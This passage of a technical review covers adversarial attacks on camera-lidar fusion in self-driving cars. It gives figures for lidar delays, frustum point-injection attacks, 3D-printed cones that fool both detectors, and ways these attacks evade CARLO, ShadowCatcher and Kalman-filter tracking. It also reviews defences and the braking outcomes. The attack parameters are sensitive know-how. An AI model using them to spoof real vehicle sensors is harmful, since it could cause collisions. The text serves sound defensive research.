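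Shahriar and colleagues delayed each sensor separately. On KITTI, a lidar delay of one frame reduced the average precision of the fusion detector MVXNet from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100 for cars and from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians. Delaying the camera instead had almost no effect. Many of the lost detections are probably objects that the network still found but placed in an outdated position.

The results for BEVFusion on nuScenes show how much an intact sensor can contribute:

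| Delay of one frame | Average precision for cars |
|---|---|
| None | 88.8 |
| Camera only | about 82 |
| Lidar only | 30.5 |
| Camera and lidar | 9.6 |

With only the lidar delayed, BEVFusion retained three times as much accuracy as it did with both sensors delayed. The camera therefore had some influence, but far too little to make up for the delayed lidar data. Annotators labelled only two frames a second in nuScenes, so if "frame" here means a labelled frame, the delay lasted half a second instead of a tenth.

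How much a fused system relies on each sensor depends on the task as well as the network. MMF-JDT, which follows objects from frame to frame, relied more on the camera. A camera delay of three frames reduced its tracking accuracy for cars by 73 per cent. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the texture in the images helps it recognise the same car again. Delaying both sensors by five frames reduced tracking accuracy by 1.4 per cent, whereas random delays of up to five frames, different for each sensor, reduced it by 60.5 per cent.

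In a driving simulation with Autoware, old lidar scans made the car fail to detect an oncoming truck and collide with it at a junction. In another run, the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed. However, the simulated car had three lidars and a camera for traffic lights, so these runs show the danger of outdated lidar data more than a failure to combine two sensors' views of the same obstacle. The researchers have not tried the attack on a physical vehicle. It also requires access to the car's internal network, unlike roadside attacks that use a patch or a mirror.

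## Why cross-checking the sensors can miss an attack

The third premise is that a fused system detects conflicts between its sensors, so that it can slow down or hand over control. According to Khan and colleagues, attacks that keep the camera and lidar data consistent are harder to detect.

An attack can succeed with or without leaving a disagreement between sensors that a check could find. The cone images that fooled DeepInteraction clearly disagreed with its correct lidar data. The printed cone of Cao, Wang and colleagues also succeeded but left no disagreement, because both detectors missed it. Most studies report only the success rate, which does not show how easily a car could notice the attack.

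### Both sensors wrong in the same way

Comparing the two sensors' detections won't reveal an attack if one physical cause misleads both detectors in the same way. In Cao and colleagues' MSF-ADV attack, that cause is the object's shape. The 3D-printed cone used in the attack still reflected laser pulses, so the raw scan contained points from it, but a check that compares only detections doesn't use those points.

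### False points along a camera's line of sight

Because the camera and the lidar measure different things, an attacker can add false data that fit both. In the frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, the attacker sends false laser echoes to the lidar and leaves the camera alone. The false points appear in the same direction as a real car, either behind it or in front of it, so the car in the image seems to account for them.

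This works because a single image shows an object's direction much more precisely than its distance. With a focal length of 721 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall at 10 m is 721 × 1.5 / 10 ≈ 108 pixels tall in the image, and so is an object 3 m tall at 20 m.

This gives the attacker more freedom with some kinds of fusion than with others. A cascaded network only requires the lidar points to lie inside the frustum. If the real car is 10 m away and 1.8 m wide, its frustum is 3.6 m wide at 20 m. With the camera 1.65 m above a flat road, the frustum at that distance extends from the road surface up to 1.35 m, which leaves plenty of room for a false car.

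Late fusion is stricter because it also compares the size and position of the boxes. Suppose an ordinary car is 20 m away, and the lidar detector places it on the road and in the right direction, but too far away. The overlap (IoU) between the camera box and the projected lidar box is 0.61 if the lidar box is at 25 m, and 0.22 if it is at 40 m. With a matching threshold of 0.5, the lidar box can be up to about 27 m away and still match. The permitted error grows in proportion to distance, so a car at 40 m could appear to be at 55 m.

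A larger false object does not remove this limit. The 3 m object at 20 m covers as many pixels as the car at 10 m, but it meets the road 59 pixels below the horizon, while the car meets it 119 pixels below. Even if the two boxes are equally wide, their IoU is only 0.29. The object would fill the car's box exactly only if its base were 1.65 m below the road.

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, calculated how far an attacker could move a lidar box while keeping it matched to the camera box, and reported displacements of over 40 m with an IoU above 0.9. Their attacker changes the 3D boxes directly, including their size and heading, instead of injecting points. They recommend keeping a vehicle's height above the ground roughly constant, but their published optimisation does not include this constraint. An object on a flat road could hardly move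 that far and still match so closely, so some of the displaced boxes are probably below the road surface. The result shows that a check on image overlap can miss large displacements, but a simple test of whether the object stands on the road would make the check much stricter.

### Tests on eight perception systems

Hallyburton and colleagues assumed an attacker who can inject up to 200 lidar points and knows roughly where the target car is, but knows nothing about the victim's software. They tested the frustum attack on eight systems:

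| Kind of system | Systems tested |
|---|---|
| Lidar only | PointPillars, PointRCNN, PIXOR |
| Cascaded fusion | Frustum-PointNet, Frustum-ConvNet |
| Feature-level fusion | AVOD, EPNET |
| Late fusion | Baidu Apollo |

The tests on all networks except Apollo simulated more than 75 million attacks on vehicles that each network normally detected in the KITTI validation images. Each attack placed 2 to 200 false points between 10 m in front of the target and 30 m behind it. For targets 15 to 40 m away, at least one combination of point count and distance from the target created a false car for nearly every vehicle on all seven networks. At 35 m, some combination also made the real car disappear in about half of the cases on every network except EPNET.

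Those figures describe the best of many attempts on each vehicle, so they overstate the chance that any single attempt would work. A real attacker would have to choose the distance in advance. But the attack needed few points. On nearly all the networks, the smallest number that worked averaged below 20, and using more than 60 added little.

A random cluster of false points spread about half a metre to each side worked nearly as well on Frustum-PointNet as a pattern copied from real cars. In one example, 20 random points placed 7 m behind a car moved its detected position, even though the car itself returned 238 points. Frustum-PointNet placed its only box for that frustum around the false points, so it missed the real car.

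In a physical test, the researchers put the laser device behind a target car, with a clear line of sight over its roof to the victim's 16-beam lidar. They moved a cluster of false points steadily away from the car and back. The lidar and the laser device stood still, though the target car moved in some runs. Aiming at a moving victim from a moving vehicle is much harder, and they had not demonstrated it.

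### How the attack passed existing defences

Hallyburton and colleagues tested three defences against the attack. All three look for physical inconsistencies in the lidar data instead of comparing it with the camera image. CARLO looks for laser beams that appear to pass through a detected object, since a real car would block them. Few beams reach the shadow behind a real car, so CARLO finds little wrong with a false car there. ShadowCatcher examines the shadow behind each detected object. SVF gives each point a confidence score based on the scan as viewed from the front, and the network has to be retrained to use these scores.

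The table gives the share of successful frustum attacks that still succeeded after the defence was added, using 10 to 200 points placed 5 to 16 m behind the target:

| Fusion network | With CARLO | With ShadowCatcher | Real objects that ShadowCatcher rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Frustum-PointNet | 99.8% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
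| EPNET | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |

SVF stopped about one attack in ten on PointPillars, the only network the researchers retrained with it. The ShadowCatcher figures need some caution because the researchers found no published code and had to rebuild it. Their version also performed worse against simpler attacks than ShadowCatcher's creators had reported. The researchers attribute the difference to unrealistic assumptions in the original tests, such as using the true object boxes.

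CARLO also gives an attacker a new way to hide a car. False points behind a real car make it look as if the laser beams passed through it, so CARLO may discard the real car as false. With 200 randomly placed points, this hid more than 40 per cent of cars 50 m away.

A fourth defence, LIFE, compares lidar with stereo cameras, but Hallyburton and colleagues analysed it without running it. They argue that it would fail because it compares objects mainly in the image plane and checks depth at only a few points. LIFE's creators acknowledge that it cannot detect most false points behind or very near real objects. The measured results cover only checks on lidar data alone, so the claim that the frustum attack defeats a camera-lidar check rests on geometry and this acknowledged limitation.

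### Comparing successive frames

A false car that appears for a single frame is unlikely to affect driving, because tracking software compares each new detection with where it expects the object to be. Hallyburton and colleagues used a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's position from its earlier movement and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Before accepting a measurement, the tracker calculates

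g = zᵀ Q⁻¹ z

where z is the difference between the measured and predicted positions and Q describes how large that difference normally is. It rejects the measurement if g is above a threshold chosen to accept 99 per cent of normal measurements. In one dimension, the threshold corresponds to about 2.6 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.5 m, the tracker accepts a false position up to 1.3 m from the prediction. It then includes that error in its estimate of the car's speed, so the next prediction already moves in the direction the attacker wants.

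In a simulated attack at a junction, ten clusters of 65 points over two seconds imitated a car accelerating towards the victim. The tracker accepted eight of the resulting detections and predicted a collision in just over a second. In a motorway scenario, five clusters in one second made the car ahead appear to speed away, which could make adaptive cruise control close the gap to the real car. Qingzhao Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that tracking can even turn an attack that works in only some frames into a continuous error, because the tracker fills in the frames between.

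The researchers also added false points in front of a real car in data from a driving simulator, then fed the altered data to Apollo. Apollo detected a new obstacle and made an emergency stop. Because they altered the recorded data first and replayed Apollo's commands afterwards, the test shows the braking decision but not a continuous attack on a moving car.

### Why a check has to tolerate disagreement

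Sensors often disagree when nobody is attacking them. In the nuScenes comparison described earlier, 31 per cent of all objects were found by only one of the two detectors. As an illustration of how many false alarms this can cause, suppose a car compares its camera and lidar ten times a second and raises an alarm whenever they disagree. If they disagree in 2 per cent of frames, the car will raise 720 alarms from 36,000 comparisons every hour. If a real attack occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, that is 7.2 million false alarms for each attack.

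Waiting for several disagreements in a row reduces the number of alarms. If errors in different frames were independent, three in a row would occur about once every three and a half hours. But they are not independent, because a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car in one frame is usually still half hidden in the next. Waiting for the third frame also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a car travelling at 25 m/s covers 5 m.

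Engineers can tighten the comparison itself, but this also makes it reject more correct measurements. Raising the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would reduce the furthest false position for a car at 20 m from about 27 m to 23.5 m. But it would also stop a correctly sized lidar box from matching its camera box if a calibration error moved it 12 pixels sideways. Even the tracker's 99 per cent threshold rejects one normal measurement in a hundred. At five measurements a second, that is 180 rejections an hour for each tracked object.

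An attacker can stay within whatever tolerance remains. The displaced car at 25 m looks like an ordinary matching error, and the false car in the motorway scenario moves too little between frames to exceed the tolerance.

### When there are no separate detections to compare

Feature-level fusion doesn't produce separate camera and lidar bounding boxes that software could compare. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes a common method that, like MMF's, attaches image features to the lidar points before the network detects objects.

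Attaching image features to each point can make a frustum attack more convincing. A false point 20 m away, directly behind a car at 10 m, projects onto the car's pixels, so the software attaches the car's features to the false point. The correct image does not expose the false distance and may even support it.

AVOD and EPNET, the two feature-level networks in the frustum study, were both highly vulnerable. But the lidar-only networks were too, so the results don't show that the image features helped the attack. Engineers could run separate camera and lidar detectors alongside a fused network and compare their results. That would make the sensors visibly disagree again in some attacks, but it would also bring back the false alarms.

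### Which attacks become easier to catch

Adding lidar makes many camera attacks easier to detect. If a printed patch makes a van 20 m away appear to be 26 m away, a camera-only car may have no independent measurement to check the camera's estimate against. A car that also measures the distance with lidar can compare the two and detect the 6 m discrepancy.

The same applies to lidar attacks that ignore the camera, which Hallyburton and colleagues call naive attacks. These attacks consistently fooled the lidar-only networks when they placed 60 or more points 5 to 8 m ahead. They rarely worked against three of the four fusion networks, and on some of those three they succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The study did not measure whether a car would raise an alarm. Still, a cross-check can find a group of lidar points with no matching object in the image, and LIFE's creators report that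 it detects such attacks well.

Making false data agree across sensors usually requires more knowledge and precision. To fake a pedestrian in both sensors' data, an attacker could project infrared light for the camera and inject points into the lidar data. Khan and Hasan assume this attacker can estimate how the two sensors are positioned relative to each other. An error of one degree in the estimated angle would move the false image about 13 pixels away from the false points. At 20 m, a pedestrian half a metre wide is only 18 pixels wide in the image, so the two would barely overlap. A car at that distance is 65 pixels wide, so its image and points would still match fairly well.

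Driving systems typically align images and scans to within tens of milliseconds, so both false signals must arrive within that window, and the attacker has to keep adjusting them as the victim moves. Khan and colleagues add that filters on automotive cameras block much of the infrared light, but that too strong a beam can saturate the image.

Khan and colleagues simulated an attack by adding matching false data to images and lidar scans, and the detector reported a pedestrian who was not there. Khan and Hasan repeated the simulation in 400 KITTI scenes and report a success rate of 85.5 per cent. They describe the target as a camera-lidar system, but the detector they name is PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues class as lidar-only. Khan and Hasan also report no test in which they altered only one sensor's data. The false lidar points alone may therefore have caused the detections,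 so this result is weak evidence that agreement between the sensors made the attack work.

The frustum attack avoids most of these demands because the fake lidar points match the camera's image of a real car. The attacker doesn't need to know the detection software, mislead the camera or place each point precisely. They still need a clear line of sight to the lidar and good aim.

Attacks on combined sensors are therefore harder to detect when they leave the compared outputs in agreement. MSF-ADV does this by misleading both detectors, and the frustum attack does it by placing false points where a camera box cannot rule them out. A patch or laser that affects one sensor and makes it contradict the other is not harder to detect, provided that the car actually compares them. The frustum attack is hard to detect only for checks that ignore the depth information in the image. In a case study by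 Hallyburton and Pajic, software compared the relative positions of vehicles in the image with those in the lidar data and exposed a displaced van that had still matched its camera box.

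## Defences for depth networks and fused perception

A defence that stops existing patches may fail against a patch designed to get around it. A useful test therefore lets the attacker optimise against the defended system and measures how much the defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack, but few published tests do both.

Letting the attacker adapt matters because a defence can make an attack harder to find without removing the weakness. Suppose software rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the image reaches the depth network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attacker's optimisation stalls. The network is still sensitive to the same patterns, and an attacker can find them by replacing the rounding with a smooth curve, much as MSF-ADV did with the edges of lidar cells. In *Adversarial Training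 of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) mention this problem with input filters and change the network instead.

### Training a depth network on attacked images

In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked images paired with the correct answers. Monodepth2 learned from video and stereo pairs without depth labels, so it has no correct depths to pair with attacked images. Engineers could use the network's own estimate for the unaltered image as the label, but that would also reinforce its ordinary mistakes.

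Cheng and colleagues adapt the method by which such networks are already trained. They paste a flat picture of a car into two neighbouring KITTI video frames, where a real board would appear. They alter the car's pixels in one frame and have the network estimate depth from it. They then use that estimate to rebuild the frame from its unaltered neighbour, and train the network to reduce the difference between the rebuilt frame and the original.

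A wrong depth estimate causes errors in the reconstructed image. With KITTI's stereo cameras, a car at 10 m has a disparity of 38.9 pixels. If the attack makes the car appear to be at 16 m, the software uses a disparity of 24.3 pixels and takes the car's pixels from a position about 15 columns off.

During training, the attack may change only a tenth of the car's pixels, but by any amount. This resembles a printed patch more closely than PGD does, a more common attack that changes every pixel slightly. The board stands 5 to 10 m away, at up to 30 degrees to either side. Training with boards up to 30 m away made the network less robust, probably because an attack on a small, distant car has little effect, so the network learns little from it.

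The table shows the mean depth error in metres before and after this training, for cars 5 to 30 m away:

| Attack on the car | Monodepth2, before | Monodepth2, after | DepthHints, before | DepthHints, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of its pixels, by any amount | 6.08 | 0.25 | 3.19 | 0.27 |
| A third of its pixels, by any amount | 9.99 | 0.52 | 6.03 | 0.48 |
| A patch covering a tenth of it | 2.71 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
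| All its pixels, by up to 10% of the brightness range | 11.68 | 1.53 | 6.44 | 1.27 |
| All its pixels, by up to 20% of the brightness range | 17.10 | 3.46 | 18.37 | 3.09 |

These white-box attacks targeted the hardened networks themselves, so the attacker could adapt to the defence. Hardening made the networks slightly less accurate on normal KITTI images. The average error rose from 2.13 to 2.16 m for Monodepth2 and from 2.02 to 2.12 m for DepthHints, and the root-mean-square error rose by 4 to 5 per cent.

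The paper's introduction compares the 0.25 m with 1.18 m for a network trained on its own earlier estimates, but that network had trained on PGD attacks. When both methods used the same sparse changes, the figures were 0.25 m and 0.94 m, still a clear advantage.

The digital patch in this test was also fairly weak, shifting the unprotected Monodepth2's depth estimates by only 2.71 m. The team used the much stronger patch from its 2022 study in a road test with a real car. That patch left a hole in the depth map, which disappeared after the training, but the researchers show this only in pictures and give no error in metres. They argue that a defence that works digitally should also work on the road, because printing and changing light weaken a patch.

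That is reasonable for patterns on the back of a car, but the training never altered anything outside the board, so it may do little against road markings or objects beside the road. It would not help against an extra lens, which makes the whole scene look consistently further away. An extended version, *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024), presents the method as a framework for any single-camera depth network.

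### Finding the patch and removing it

Other defences leave the depth network unchanged and clean the input image before the network processes it. Cheng and colleagues describe an early example in which a second network predicts which pixels matter for depth, and software masks the rest. The method targets faint noise spread over the image. A patch on the car ahead might well survive the masking, because the car's pixels matter for depth.

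*ODDR* (2023) looks for the patch by cutting the image into small pieces, extracting features from each and searching for a cluster that differs statistically from the rest. It then represents the area around that cluster with fewer numbers, which keeps its broad appearance but removes the fine detail that an optimised pattern depends on.

ODDR reduced the mean depth error under SSAP, a patch attack on depth networks, from 0.59 to 0.1, presumably on a normalised scale rather than in metres. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports a performance loss of 1 to 2 per cent on clean images, but it describes ODDR as a defence for image classification and object detection, so the loss for depth estimation may differ.

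An attacker who knows about the filter could add another term to the patch's loss that penalises standing out from the surroundings. This would leave fewer patterns to choose from and probably weaken the attack. But some attacks need no unusual pattern. π-Jack uses ordinary flags and poles, and a filter that blurred all such objects would also blur real obstacles.

### Averaging over shifted copies of the image

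Most defences for depth estimation date from before the large pretrained models. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, tested a method on depth networks built on DINOv2, the general-purpose vision network from which Depth Anything also started. It needs no retraining. Software shifts the image by a few pixels, computes the network's internal features, shifts the features back and averages them over all the shifts:

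φ_avg(x) = (1/N) Σ Aᵢ φ(gᵢ(x))

Here gᵢ shifts the image x, φ computes the features, and Aᵢ realigns them with the original image. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49 copies. If the attack caused unrelated errors in the 49 copies, averaging would reduce the typical error in the features to a seventh of its size.

The improvement in depth was much smaller than this. The researchers attacked indoor photographs by changing every pixel by up to 3 per cent of the brightness range:

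| Network | Average relative error, no attack | With attack | With attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base size | 10.0% | 16.8% | 15.5% |
| DINOv2, large size | 9.3% | 16.3% | 15.9% |

By this measure, the defence undid 19 per cent of the damage on the smaller network and 6 per cent on the larger one. The 68.3 per cent in the paper's abstract is the best of eight results and is for the squared relative error on the smaller network.

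The adaptive-attack tests used small photographs and an adversarially trained classifier. In these tests, the defence raised accuracy under a strong attack from 46.4 to 55.2 per cent, or to 52.4 per cent when the attacker optimised through all the shifted copies. Accuracy on normal images barely changed. The depth tests did not include patches, and the method probably does little against them. Patches optimised with expectation over transformation already work from many positions, so shifting the image by three pixels should not disrupt them.

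Lao and colleagues' defence also reduced a stereo network's average error under attack from 64.0 to 18.0, but an older technique that adds random noise to the input reduced it to 11.1 in the same test. In a separate speed test on an older graphics card, the 49 copies added 0.06 seconds per image, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 1.5 m.

### Filtering and retraining a fused system

Cao and colleagues tried two kinds of defence against the altered objects of MSF-ADV. The first was to degrade the camera and lidar inputs in one of four ways: fewer brightness levels, median smoothing, JPEG compression or an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce normal inputs). Mild degradation sometimes disrupted the attack, but stronger degradation made it more successful again because neither detector could then find even a normal cone.

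Median smoothing, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, worked best. It reduced the attack's success rate from 100 to 66 per cent without making the normal cone harder to detect. The researchers note that attackers have bypassed all four methods in other settings, but did not adapt MSF-ADV to do the same.

They also retrained a camera network, YOLO v3, with altered objects in its training data, but could not do the same for Apollo's networks because Baidu has not released the training data. With the retrained camera network, the attack on a bench succeeded 69 per cent of the time, and the system still found every normal bench. Because the attack has to fool both detectors, a better camera network alone can prevent it.

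Full adversarial training did worse, with the attack still succeeding 95 per cent of the time after 900 passes through the training data. Each training example requires rendering an object for both sensors and attacking two networks, so the researchers allowed only two optimisation steps. The training probably failed because two steps are too few to produce a strong attack.

Developers can also train fused networks on data in which one sensor is wrong. In the simplified detector from an earlier section, which scored an object as 0.2a + 0.8b, the attacker lowered the camera feature a from 1 to −2 while the lidar feature b stayed at 1, and the score fell below the threshold of 0.5. If training taught the network to treat any value of a below 0 as 0, a false camera feature could lower the score only to 0.8, and the network would still detect the object from the lidar alone. The camera would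 keep its normal influence in ordinary traffic.

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2021), Yang and colleagues train the fusion step to compare the inputs, find the one that does not fit and pass on only the others. The odd one out is easy to define when there are three sensors. If the car has only a camera and a lidar, the network can detect that they conflict but needs some other clue to decide which is wrong.

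### What a certificate guarantees

Testing can show that known attacks fail, but not that every attack will. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the output. The usual method is randomised smoothing, in which software adds random noise to the input many times and the classifier's most frequent answer wins. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such certificates, gives the size of the guaranteed region as

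r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(E₀) − Φ⁻¹(E₁)]

where σ is the strength of the noise, E₀ a cautious low estimate of the winner's share of the votes, and E₁ a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90 and 10 per cent, r is 0.64. The winning answer cannot change, at the chosen level of statistical confidence, as long as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes stays below 0.64.

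An L2 distance of 0.64 is a very small change for a physical attack. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which is an L2 distance of √3, or about 1.7. A patch on one ninth of the rear of a car 20 m away covers about 390 pixels, and to stay within 0.64 it could change each colour value by only about 2 per cent of the brightness range. Cao and colleagues left certified defences out of their tests for this reason.

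*MMCert* (2024), which presents itself as the first certified defence for models with several kinds of input, limits the number of altered values instead of the size of each change. For each vote, the model receives a small random sample of the data from each sensor. Suppose the attacker alters r_C of n_C pixels and r_L of n_L lidar readings, and each vote uses k_C pixels and k_L readings. The share of votes that contain no altered data is about

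p = (1 − r_C/n_C)^k_C × (1 − r_L/n_L)^k_L

The attacker can change only the remaining votes. At worst, all of these switch from the winner to the runner-up, so the answer is safe if the winner leads by more than 2(1 − p). (This is a simplified version of the argument.)

Consider a patch 1 m square on a car ahead, with 100 pixels per vote and a KITTI image of about 466,000 pixels:

| Attack | Share of votes without altered data | Lead needed |
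|---|---|---|
| Patch at 20 m (1,300 pixels) | 76% | 49 percentage points |
| Same patch, and 200 of 100,000 lidar readings altered, with 100 readings per vote | 62% | 76 percentage points |
| Patch at 7 m (10,600 pixels) | 10% | No lead is enough |

The guarantee stops holding as the car approaches, when the danger is greatest. Using fewer pixels per vote would make it hold at closer range, but the model would then have to recognise a street from a few dozen pixels and would be less accurate on normal data.

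Several attacks in this report exceed any limit on the number of altered values. An extra lens moves almost every pixel, and an old lidar scan with a new timestamp replaces almost every point. A texture over a whole vehicle fills much of the image at close range. A certificate also guarantees only that the model's output stays the same under attack, so a model that already misses a pedestrian can be certified even though it will still miss that pedestrian.

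Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive a single robustness guarantee for inputs that mix continuous and discrete values. They tested it on safety filters for text and images. Attacks on a camera and a lidar together involve a similar mixture, since pixels change gradually while lidar points appear or vanish, but adapting the proof to these sensors would require separate work.

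### Five attacks and five consistency checks

A consistency check tests whether the detectors' results agree, without changing the detectors themselves. Khan and colleagues list the lack of defences that take account of consistency between sensors among the field's main gaps. Two recent proposals, the reliability weights of Cao, Jaber and colleagues and Hallyburton and Pajic's comparison of vehicles' relative positions, partly fill this gap, but neither has been thoroughly tested against attacks.

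An example shows what different checks can detect. A car stands 20 m ahead on a straight road, and an attacker does one of five things:

- A printed patch on the car makes the camera's depth estimate 26 m.
- Injected lidar points form a false car 7 m ahead, where the road is empty.
- A frustum attack adds lidar points behind the real car, and the detected box moves to 25 m.
- Interference removes the real car's lidar points.
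- An MSF-ADV cone stands in the lane, and both detectors miss it.

| Check | Patch | False car on empty road | False points behind the car | Removed lidar points | Altered cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar shadows and occlusion | Missed | Detected | Mostly missed | Missed | Missed |
| Overlap of camera and lidar boxes | Missed | Detected | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Camera depth against lidar distance | Detected | Detected | Detected at short range | Detected | Missed |
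| Tracking over time | Missed if steady | Missed if it lasts | Missed if gradual | Bridged briefly | Missed |
| Radar | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected | Uncertain |

Most of these entries are inferred from what each check compares, and researchers have tested only a few directly. The cone is the hardest case because there is no detection to check. Its lidar points are still in the raw scan, so software that tries to identify the source of every group of points above the road could find the cone, but would also react to plastic bags and spray.

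### Lidar shadows and occlusion

A solid object blocks the laser beams that hit it. A box 1 m tall, 10 m from a lidar mounted 1.75 m above the road, hides the road behind it up to a distance of about 23 m. Injected points block nothing, so beams still reach the road behind a false car. CARLO and ShadowCatcher both look for signs of this.

CARLO works well against false cars directly ahead of the sensor. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt it and confirmed the original results there. But when they placed the false car 30 m away, the attack succeeded almost as often as without CARLO, because fewer beams point at a car at that distance. On a scanner like KITTI's, roughly 4,700 beams point at a car 7 m away, so an attacker with 200 false points leaves nearly all of them free to pass through. At 30 m, only about 260 beams point at the car, so 200 false points can fill most of it.

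Because CARLO works only at close range, an attacker can make a false car first appear far away. In one example, a false car appeared at 40 m and moved to 30 m and then 20 m without CARLO rejecting it. By the time such a car is close enough for CARLO to work, the tracking software has followed it for many frames and the vehicle may have started to brake.

In the researchers' reconstruction, ShadowCatcher rejected 68 per cent of the real objects that PointPillars found in clean data, and still let through 91 per cent of frustum attacks. The researchers attribute the better original results partly to its creators tuning it on the same data they used to test it. Neither method helps against attacks that remove points, because both examine only objects that the detector has found.

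### Measuring the distance twice

Comparing the lidar's distance with a distance estimated from images removes the weakness that the frustum attack exploits, if the image-based estimate is accurate enough. Even without an attack, Monodepth2's errors on KITTI average 2.1 m, with a root-mean-square error of 4.6 m. An alarm triggered by every 5 m discrepancy would therefore go off often in normal traffic.

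Stereo cameras are more precise nearby, but the advantage shrinks with distance. With KITTI's cameras, false points 5 m behind a real car produce this disagreement:

| Real car | False points | Difference in disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 25 m | 3.9 px |
| 40 m | 45 m | 1.1 px |
| 60 m | 65 m | 0.5 px |

The difference is easy to measure at 20 m, but at 60 m it is about as large as an ordinary matching error. The stereo defence LIFE checks depth at too few points to use the difference reliably.

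An attacker can also target the stereo cameras. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes a patch, optimised on KITTI images, that disrupted the depth estimates of five stereo networks without being adapted to each one. The test used images from an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial depth camera, and the patch still worked when the researchers turned it. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports large disparity errors from another patch in a driving simulator and in the real world.

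An adversarial patch that corrupts the stereo depth estimate would normally make it disagree with the lidar, and a check that compares the two would raise an alarm. To avoid the alarm, the attacker would have to make both sensors give the same wrong distance, which is much harder than corrupting just one. But if patches caused frequent alarms, engineers might have to give the stereo estimate less weight.

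### What earlier frames can and cannot correct

A tracker can retain a car that the detector misses for a frame or two, and checking detections against a map can expose a false vehicle where no vehicle could be. A steady or slowly changing attack can still get past the tracker, as the frustum attack did.

Zhang and colleagues measured how long the protection lasts in detectors with built-in memory. They removed points in a 40-degree sector around a vehicle and tested a version of CenterPoint that combines four lidar scans. It missed the vehicle about 47 per cent of the time after one altered scan, and about 90 per cent of the time once all four were altered. At ten scans per second, the memory delayed the full effect by only 0.3 seconds.

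Recovery was faster. The miss rate dropped to about 15 per cent with the first normal scan after the attack, although three of the four scans were still altered. The detector evidently relies mainly on the current scan and uses the older ones to refine the result. That speeds up recovery but also lets a new attack take effect almost at once.

Latent Occupancy Tracking, a module added to PHiM to predict which areas are occupied, reduced the share of vehicles missed by 4 to 5 percentage points in the two widest sectors, where a tenth of the points remained. In the narrower sectors, where 97 to 100 per cent of the points were gone, the reduction was at most about 2 percentage points.

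The module did not reduce the success of injection overall. In the worst case, the share of false vehicles that PHiM accepted rose from 24 to 30 per cent. On normal data, the module raised PHiM's accuracy from 49.0 to 54.3 out of 100, though both versions had trained on only a twentieth of the Waymo data. Better detectors generally resisted removal more, so the module may have helped against removal partly by making PHiM a better detector, and not only through its memory.

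Raising the detection confidence threshold would not filter out the false vehicles either, because on most of the detectors at least a fifth of these vehicles had a confidence above 0.7. Zhang and colleagues suspect that pasting recorded cars into training scenes teaches detectors to accept injected ones, so they conclude that training has to change as well.

### Radar as a third sensor

Neither a printed patch nor an injected laser pulse changes a radar reading. In the frustum example, radar would still detect the real car at 20 m and nothing at 25 m. Radar could also show which sensor is right when the lidar has lost a car that the camera still detects.

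Radar is less useful for small or non-metallic objects. A plastic cone may return only a weak echo, and radar's coarse angular resolution makes it hard to tell whether an echo comes from the lane or the verge. If the car discards weak echoes to avoid false alarms, radar cannot reveal an altered cone that the other two sensors have missed.

As an alternative to radar, Cao and colleagues suggest adding more cameras and lidars that view the same area from different positions, so that one object has to fool the sensors from several viewpoints at once. They tested neither idea, and they warn that the best radar detectors are also neural networks. Adding radar makes an attack harder but does not rule it out, since Zhu, Miao and colleagues have already hidden a vehicle from cameras, lidar and radar.

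## From perception error to collision

Even an attack that gets past every defence only gives the car a wrong distance or makes it miss an object. Whether the car then crashes depends on how the error changes as the car approaches the object, and on what the rest of its software does over the next second or two.

### Braking six metres too late

A car travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. It needs

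v² / (2a) = 16.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 19.8 m

to stop. Suppose it brakes at the last possible moment, and an attack makes the obstacle appear 6 m further away than it is. The car starts braking at 13.8 m and hits the obstacle at

√(2 × 7 × 6) ≈ 9.2 m/s, or about 33 km/h

The original speed cancels out, so any car going faster than 33 km/h that brakes this hard and 6 m too late hits the obstacle at the same speed. A car that plans to stop 10 m short of the obstacle would still stop 4 m short. But if the brakes take hold half a second after the decision to brake, the car travels another 8.3 m.

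A constant error of 6 m is a simplification, because attacks that make a car at 20 m appear to be at 26 m can have very different effects at other distances. An extra lens causes a constant percentage error, while a fixed loss of disparity matters less as the car gets closer. The table assumes that the car brakes once the estimated distance has fallen to 19.8 m:

| Error | Estimate at 10 m | Braking starts at | Impact speed | Time to collision, calculated at 20 m |
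|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 m | 16 m | 13.8 m | 33 km/h | 1.56 s |
| Always 30 per cent | 13 m | 15.3 m | 29 km/h | 1.20 s |
| Always 4.5 pixels of disparity | 11.3 m | 16.1 m | 26 km/h | 0.92 s |

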